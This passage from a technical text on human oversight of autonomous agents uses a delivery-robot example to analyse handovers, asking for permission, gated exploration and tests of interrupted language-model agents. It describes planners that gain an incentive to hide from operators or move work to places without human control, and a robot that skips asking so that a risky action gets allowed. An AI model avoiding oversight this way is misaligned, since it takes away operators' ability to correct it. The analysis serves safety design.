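| Adversary with α = 0.2 | 40 | 18.0 | 5.5 |

Hiding behind the parked van carries a penalty of 0.5. It gains the robot 0.6 if the robot plans with the estimate of τ from the log, and 1.8 if it plans for the worst τ within 0.2 of that estimate. The larger gain comes from the robot's more pessimistic assumption about the operator, who is the same in both cases and may be an excellent driver.

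If operators always finished the crossing by hand, overrides would benefit the robot, but a robust planner with a radius above 0.083 would be pessimistic enough to treat them as harmful.

Part of the problem arises because the planner allows for error only in its estimate of the human. $T$ is estimated from the 40 crossings in the log that operators did not override, and τ̂ from the 10 that they did. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the radius for $T$ should be about half that for τ̂. With a radius of 0.2 for τ̂ and 0.1 for $T$, the worst case for a crossing without an override is 17.5, because the robot gets stuck more often. An override then adds 6.5 instead of 11.5, close to the 5.5 it adds when the planner treats both estimates as exact. The crossing as a whole now looks worse, at 18.8, so the robot will take the underpass unless the planner also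 allows for error in its estimate of that route. But it does so mainly because the road is risky, and it has much less reason to hide from the operator.

Causal indifference holds λ fixed when the robot compares ways of crossing, which removes the incentive to hide behind the van even under a pessimistic τ. But this doesn't determine whether the robot takes the road or the underpass. If the engineer sets λ to zero in the underpass because nobody ever intervenes there, a pessimistic robot will still move its deliveries to places without human control.

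### Limiting the pessimism

The planner can limit this effect by assuming the worst only about physical hazards. It keeps its best estimate of which manoeuvre the operator will choose, but allows for the manoeuvre going wrong more often than expected. If up to 5 more in every 100 of the operator's manoeuvres might leave the robot stuck in the road, the cost after an override rises from 18 to 20.1. The same allowance for the robot's own driving raises the cost without an override from 12.5 to 15. An override still adds about 5, so the robot has no extra reason to avoid people. Crossing as a whole now costs 16, so the robot takes the underpass.

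This gives up protection against errors about the operator's choices. The running example has this kind of error, because the current operators drive well but prefer the detour. The robot takes the better route here only because it overestimates the danger of the road. With an allowance of 1 in 100, it would cross at a predicted cost of 14.1, without any information about the new instructions.

The engineer can instead plan for the worst case only in handover states, where a person might receive control. The planner first rejects any stretch of road where an operator might plausibly choose a manoeuvre that would leave the robot in a dangerous position or a dead end. It then compares the remaining routes by their average cost under τ̂. A crossing where the worst plausible handback means a long detour passes the first step, but one beside a tram line may not. Tian and colleagues' system divides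 the work similarly. Its monitor checks only for collisions, and a planner that uses ordinary predictions handles everything else.

With this rule, rare disasters no longer increase the penalty for every override. However, the rule does not protect the robot against errors that cause large losses without being dangerous. At the crossing, the robot would keep losing 1.2 per trip until somebody noticed the detours. The rule works only if the engineer includes every place where an override might begin, which under supervision means the middle of the road as well as the kerb. It also needs a matching test for unsupervised driving. Otherwise, a route where nobody can take over would pass automatically, and the planner would again favour places without people.

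For the delivery robot, a mixed approach seems most sensible. The worst case should decide which positions are acceptable for a takeover, and the robot's own driving should meet the same standard. An average over plausible operators should decide the route. After a run of surprising handbacks, the engineer should re-estimate τ and keep the robot on the underpass in the meantime. The robot can also rely less on τ̂ by asking before it crosses, since it can wait safely at the kerb.

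## Deciding when to ask, hand over or carry on

Before it leaves the kerb, the delivery robot can choose how much human control to invite as well as which way to go. Suppose it asks the operator for permission to cross. The question costs 1, which covers the wait and the operator's attention. The operator approves with probability 0.8, and the robot then crosses without supervision at an average cost of 12.5. If the operator refuses, it takes the underpass. The expected cost is

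$$1 + 0.8 \times 12.5 + 0.2 \times 15 = 14.$$

τ doesn't appear in this sum, because nobody takes control of the robot.

| Choice at the kerb | Cost under τ̂ from the log | Cost with the current operators |
|---|---|---|
| Cross under supervision | 13.6 | 16.2 |
| Ask first | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Take the underpass | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Cross without supervision | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If the robot isn't yet allowed to cross without supervision or permission, asking becomes its best choice once the average cost after an override exceeds 20. In four crossings out of five, the operator lets the robot cross whether or not it asks, so asking only adds the cost of the question. In the fifth, asking leads to a refusal and the underpass, at a cost of 15, while not asking leads to an override, whose outcome depends on τ. The robot therefore asks five questions for each override it avoids, which is worthwhile only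 if the average cost after an override is more than 5 above that of the underpass. If operators stepped in at only one crossing in 20, the threshold would be 35.

Asking when τ̂ is right wastes 0.4 per trip, while crossing under supervision when τ̂ is wrong wastes 2.2. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the operators now behave as in the right-hand column is above about 15%. The engineer in the Bayesian example put that chance at 20%, so the robot in that example should ask.

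### What the comparison assumes

The table does not include a penalty for the time the operator spends watching a supervised crossing. If that penalty is 0.4 per crossing, asking is just as good as a supervised crossing, even when τ̂ is right.

It also assumes that operators refuse requests as often as they would override. An operator who answers requests all day may start to approve them without looking, and a cautious one may refuse far more often. Asking is better than going straight to the underpass only if the operator approves more than 40% of requests.

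The threshold also depends on when the operator can step in. A good operator steps in mostly at crossings that would have gone badly. If refusals catch the same crossings as overrides would, both options improve by the same amount and the threshold stays at 20. But an operator who approves a crossing can't see the car that will come round the corner ten seconds later. If overrides catch every crossing in which the robot would have got stuck, and refusals catch no more of them than chance would, the threshold rises to 30, just below the current operators' average of 31.

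The calculation depends on the rule that a refusal leaves the robot where it is, still in control. If the operator responds to a request by taking over, as can happen in Shekhar and colleagues' model, the cost again depends on τ.

The robot could also ask the operator to drive it across. If the operator always gets it to the far side, this costs 10 plus the operator's effort, so it is better than asking for permission when that effort costs less than 4.

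### Permission to try more autonomy

Crossing without supervision has the lowest cost in the table, but this figure is also the least reliable. If operators have been stepping in where the robot would have failed, its success rate without them could be as low as 76%, as in the earlier example of 100 crossings. An unsupervised crossing would then cost 22. The only direct way to measure that rate is to let the robot cross alone, which is risky enough that the robot shouldn't make the decision itself.

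Basich and colleagues deal with this through gated exploration. Learning agents normally explore by sometimes trying an option that doesn't look best. In gated exploration, the agent needs a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy that its autonomy profile doesn't yet allow:

1. The agent picks a level next to its current one. It favours levels with a low expected cost $q$, choosing each with a probability proportional to $e^{-q}$. A robot that now crosses under supervision would pick crossing alone (12.5) about 4.5 times as often as asking first (14).
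2. If the profile rules out that level, the agent asks a person to allow it.
3. If the person agrees, the agent can use the level in its plans and starts to collect feedback there.

The designer still has to choose the starting profile. A profile with a single level for each action is safe, but it may permanently prevent the agent from reaching the best level. A profile that allows every level slows down learning and lets the agent act alone where it shouldn't. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser limits where the consequences would be minor.

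Their proof that the agent ends up at the best level requires an unbroken chain of levels from the starting point to the best one, all of which the person would allow. An operator who would let the robot cross alone but never has time to supervise it would break the chain.

The highest level of autonomy that people allow isn't always the best, because more autonomy can bring more interventions. With the current operators, the robot does better by asking than by crossing under supervision. People who underrate a system keep it at a lower level than it could manage. Basich and colleagues suggest standard criteria for feedback and a training phase in which people watch the system work.

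Requiring permission protects against dangerous experiments, but it doesn't correct the agent's cost estimates. A robot with the old τ̂ would request supervised crossings because it expects to save 0.4 on each. The operator would probably agree because the request would look safe, and the robot would then lose 2.2 per trip.

### When the human should take over

Banik and Hovakimyan look at the same decision from the side of the team. Because control is part of the dynamics in their model, they can calculate who should have it at each step. While the agent is in control, the choice depends on three numbers:

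- $h$ is what it costs the human to take over, for example the effort of switching attention.
- $a$ is what it costs the agent to request a handover.
- $p$ is the probability that an override attempt succeeds when the agent hasn't requested a handover.

Let $d$ be the cost advantage of human control, which is the cost-to-go if the agent keeps control minus the cost-to-go if the human has it. An override attempt saves $pd - h$ on average, because the human pays $h$ even if the attempt fails. An agreed handover always works, but both sides pay for it, so it saves $d - h - a$. Comparing the two with each other and with doing nothing shows that an override is best for the team when

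$$\frac{h}{p} \le d \le \frac{a}{1-p}.$$

With $h = 3$, $a = 4$ and $p = 0.6$, this range runs from 5 to 10. Below 5, the agent should keep control. Above 10, the agent should make a request, because a failed override would do enough harm to justify the burden of asking. The range exists only if $p$ is at least $h/(h+a)$, here about 0.43. If overrides succeed less often, the human should take control only by agreement.

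For less reliable overrides, the published theorem contains a mistake. At $p = 0.2$ the two bounds are 15 and 5. If human control has an advantage of 6, the theorem's condition for a handover is met, although the two sides would lose 7 to gain 6. The proof compares a handover with an override attempt but never with leaving the agent in control. The correct condition for a handover in this case is that $d$ exceeds $h + a$.

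Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule on a simulated lane-keeping car. It lowered a bound on the total cost by 18.65% compared with constant autonomy, but constant human control alone lowered it by 17.64%. The test also provides little evidence about overrides. Its $p$ was 0.6, below the 0.67 needed for an override to be worthwhile, so control should have switched only by agreement.

The formulas don't suit the companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, where $p$ is the human's inclination to intervene. A person who isn't inclined to intervene makes no attempt, so $h$ doesn't apply. The average saving would therefore be $p(d-h)$, which is positive whenever $d$ exceeds $h$, however small $p$ is. The paper concludes that a tired or trusting operator needs a larger advantage before stepping in only because the formula counts $h$ even when no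 override happens.

In the companion paper's simulated drone task, the optimal switching rule had a total cost of 40.5, which was 6% lower than constant human control (43.2) and 11% lower than constant autonomy (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which don't match its own table. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was too far off target, did worst at 55.3. It switched only about half as often as the optimal rule, so bad timing probably explains its higher total cost better than needless switching does.

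The crossing example shows that the shared-cost assumption in both papers can miss some of an operator's reasons for overriding. With the current operators, the average cost after an override is 31. If $h = 3$ and $p = 0.6$, an operator who shared the robot's costs would need an advantage of at least 5, so they would step in only if they expected a cost of 36 or more from leaving the robot alone. That means at least a 52% chance that it gets stuck. Real operators override one crossing in five, and the robot gets stuck in only 5% of those they leave alone. A count of overrides can't distinguish between two explanations for this. Operators may be very good at spotting the dangerous crossings. They may also care about something outside the robot's cost function, such as not frightening pedestrians or following company instructions, in which case the model would count a reasonable override as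 a mistake.

Other researchers have studied when an agent has an incentive to ask for oversight. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an agent that either acts ("play") or defers ("ask") while a person decides at the same moment whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees, so nobody can override an agent that plays. They prove that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the person doesn't lose. The proof requires that one shared quantity drives both sides' incentives, and that the person has no separate reason to want more questions, such as learning about the robot from them. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information. In the main example, a warehouse robot detects a damaged shelf that its operator can't see.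 Grabbing an item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator puts the chance of damage at 30%. The grab therefore seems to be worth 49 on average, and an operator who infers nothing from a question would allow it. The robot expects this and doesn't ask, and the load probably falls. If the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will stop the grab whenever the robot asks. A delivery robot that asks at every crossing can't warn its operator this way.

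### Handover as a process

A handover takes time, because a person has to notice the request, understand the situation and reach for the controls. Wray and colleagues describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a model the agent can't see the true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible one and updates these as evidence comes in. The model has these parts:

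- The state covers the time remaining, the last message sent and the condition of the human, who may be distracted.
- The actions are the messages the agent can send, plus one that aborts the transfer.
- The observations come from imperfect sensors that monitor the human.

The agent has to get the person's attention in time without annoying them, so it gradually makes its messages more insistent. Solving this model gives the probability that a transfer succeeds. The route planner uses that probability as its control-transfer function, so it doesn't have to plan each message.

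Suppose the crossing robot's operator is attentive with probability 0.4. An attentive operator answers a given message with probability 0.9, and a distracted one with probability 0.3. The first message therefore gets an answer 54% of the time. If it gets none, the probability that the operator is attentive falls from 0.4 to about 0.09. The chance of getting at least one answer to three messages is 79%. If the robot takes the underpass when nobody replies, and the messages still add 1 in total to the cost, the expected cost of asking first rises from 14 to 14.4. If the chance of getting any answer were below half, taking the underpass without asking would have a lower expected cost.

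Wray and colleagues assume that the agent can always abort safely, as when a car pulls over. The robot can do this at the kerb by staying there, but not in the middle of the road, where a 21% chance of silence could leave it in front of traffic. It should therefore complete or abandon any planned handover before it leaves the kerb. Wray and colleagues call a system "strong" if its best policy guarantees that the actor in control can always act. To show that a system is strong, its designers have to prove that the transfer process is reliable, and a 79% success rate with no safe fallback wouldn't be enough.

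### Picking up after a handback

When the operator lets go of the controls, the agent's old plan may no longer apply. The agent should then do four things:

1. Observe the current state before acting, including anything the person changed besides the robot's position.
2. Check which results of earlier steps still hold.
3. Plan again from this state, using its own cost-to-go.
4. Record the handback state and update τ̂.

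If the operator has left the robot on the detour, for example, the parcel is still on board and the address is still right, but the arrival time the customer was given is now wrong, and the green light the robot requested at the crossing is no longer useful.

What the agent should do next also depends on why the person took over. Huq and colleagues found that people often took over from a web agent that kept repeating useless actions, carried out a few steps to get it moving and then let it continue. An agent that then resumes its old plan may fall back into the same loop. Similarly, a robot that an operator has returned to the near kerb shouldn't automatically try to cross again. The override shows that someone is watching, and in the earlier example, having an attentive operator raised the cost of the next crossing to 15.25, above the underpass's 15. This is also a good time to ask the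 operator, who is very likely to answer.

Updating τ̂ can change the robot's choice quickly. With only ten overrides in the log, one more detour raises the average cost after an override from 18 to 20, where asking and crossing under supervision are equally good. A second detour raises it to 21.7, and the robot should start to ask. After that, only scheduled test crossings will improve τ̂.

For software agents, it's harder to establish what still holds. According to *Do Not Restart* (2026), a model that takes over a half-finished task from another should start from the state reached so far, keep the choices already accepted and the effects already produced, and finish what remains. If the user has confirmed which invoice to pay, the new model must not pick a different one. *Planarian* (2026) covers the opposite danger, in which the agent's history lists changes that no longer exist because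 someone has restored an earlier version of the files or database. The system then has to tell the agent what is different. According to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), a practical handoff should include known effects, unresolved alternatives, remaining obligations and permitted next actions. A person who hands back control could supply the same list, but an operator who has just steered a robot out of traffic probably won't write one, so the system should draft it from the log.

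### Tests of interrupted agents

Recent tests suggest that agents built on language models often fail to check what has changed. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted six models partway through 165 web tasks with a message that added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 55% of the tasks, while Mistral Large 3 completed just over a fifth. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. In one failed run, the user changed the starting point for a comparison of walking and driving times, but the agent left the old one in the map's search form and reported times for the wrong route. The models tested are about a year old, so current ones would probably score higher.

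Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, changed maths and programming problems while open-weight models were still reasoning about them. Performance dropped by up to 60% when the change came late. The main cause was what they call self-doubt, in which the model treats the update as suspect and keeps working on the original problem. They then added a short note, worded as the model's own thought, that the update was verified and the reasoning had to change. This removed the drop on two easier sets of maths problems but only reduced it on competition maths and programming.

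Agents that act in simulated physical environments have a similar weakness. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined cases in which such agents kept a wrong belief despite contradictory observations. The agent's success rate rose when the researchers added a description of the true state to its history. This suggests that after a human overrides a robot, the system should state the new position explicitly rather than rely on the agent to infer it from the camera. Web agents can also miss evidence in plain view. In two case studies from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the agent's final answer contradicted the page in front of it. One of these pages showed a status of "pending".

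These tests only approximate a handback. Zou and colleagues' simulated users send messages but never change anything themselves, and Wu and colleagues' problems have no environment to change. *SWE-Touch* changes the code but tells the agent that the user made the edit. *EnvOS* (2026) is closer to the case of a silent operator. It changes a value after the agent has read it, in some runs without notice, and the agent passes only if it checks the value again.

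A test of handback would also need to measure how much an explanation from the operator helps. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses a suitable design to study coding agents that resume another agent's interrupted work. It keeps the code, the handoff point and the new agent the same, varies only the information the new agent receives, and measures how many steps and how much text that agent needs to finish the task. With a person in place of the first agent, the same experiment could show whether a one-line note such as "road closed, use the underpass" saves more effort than it takes to write.
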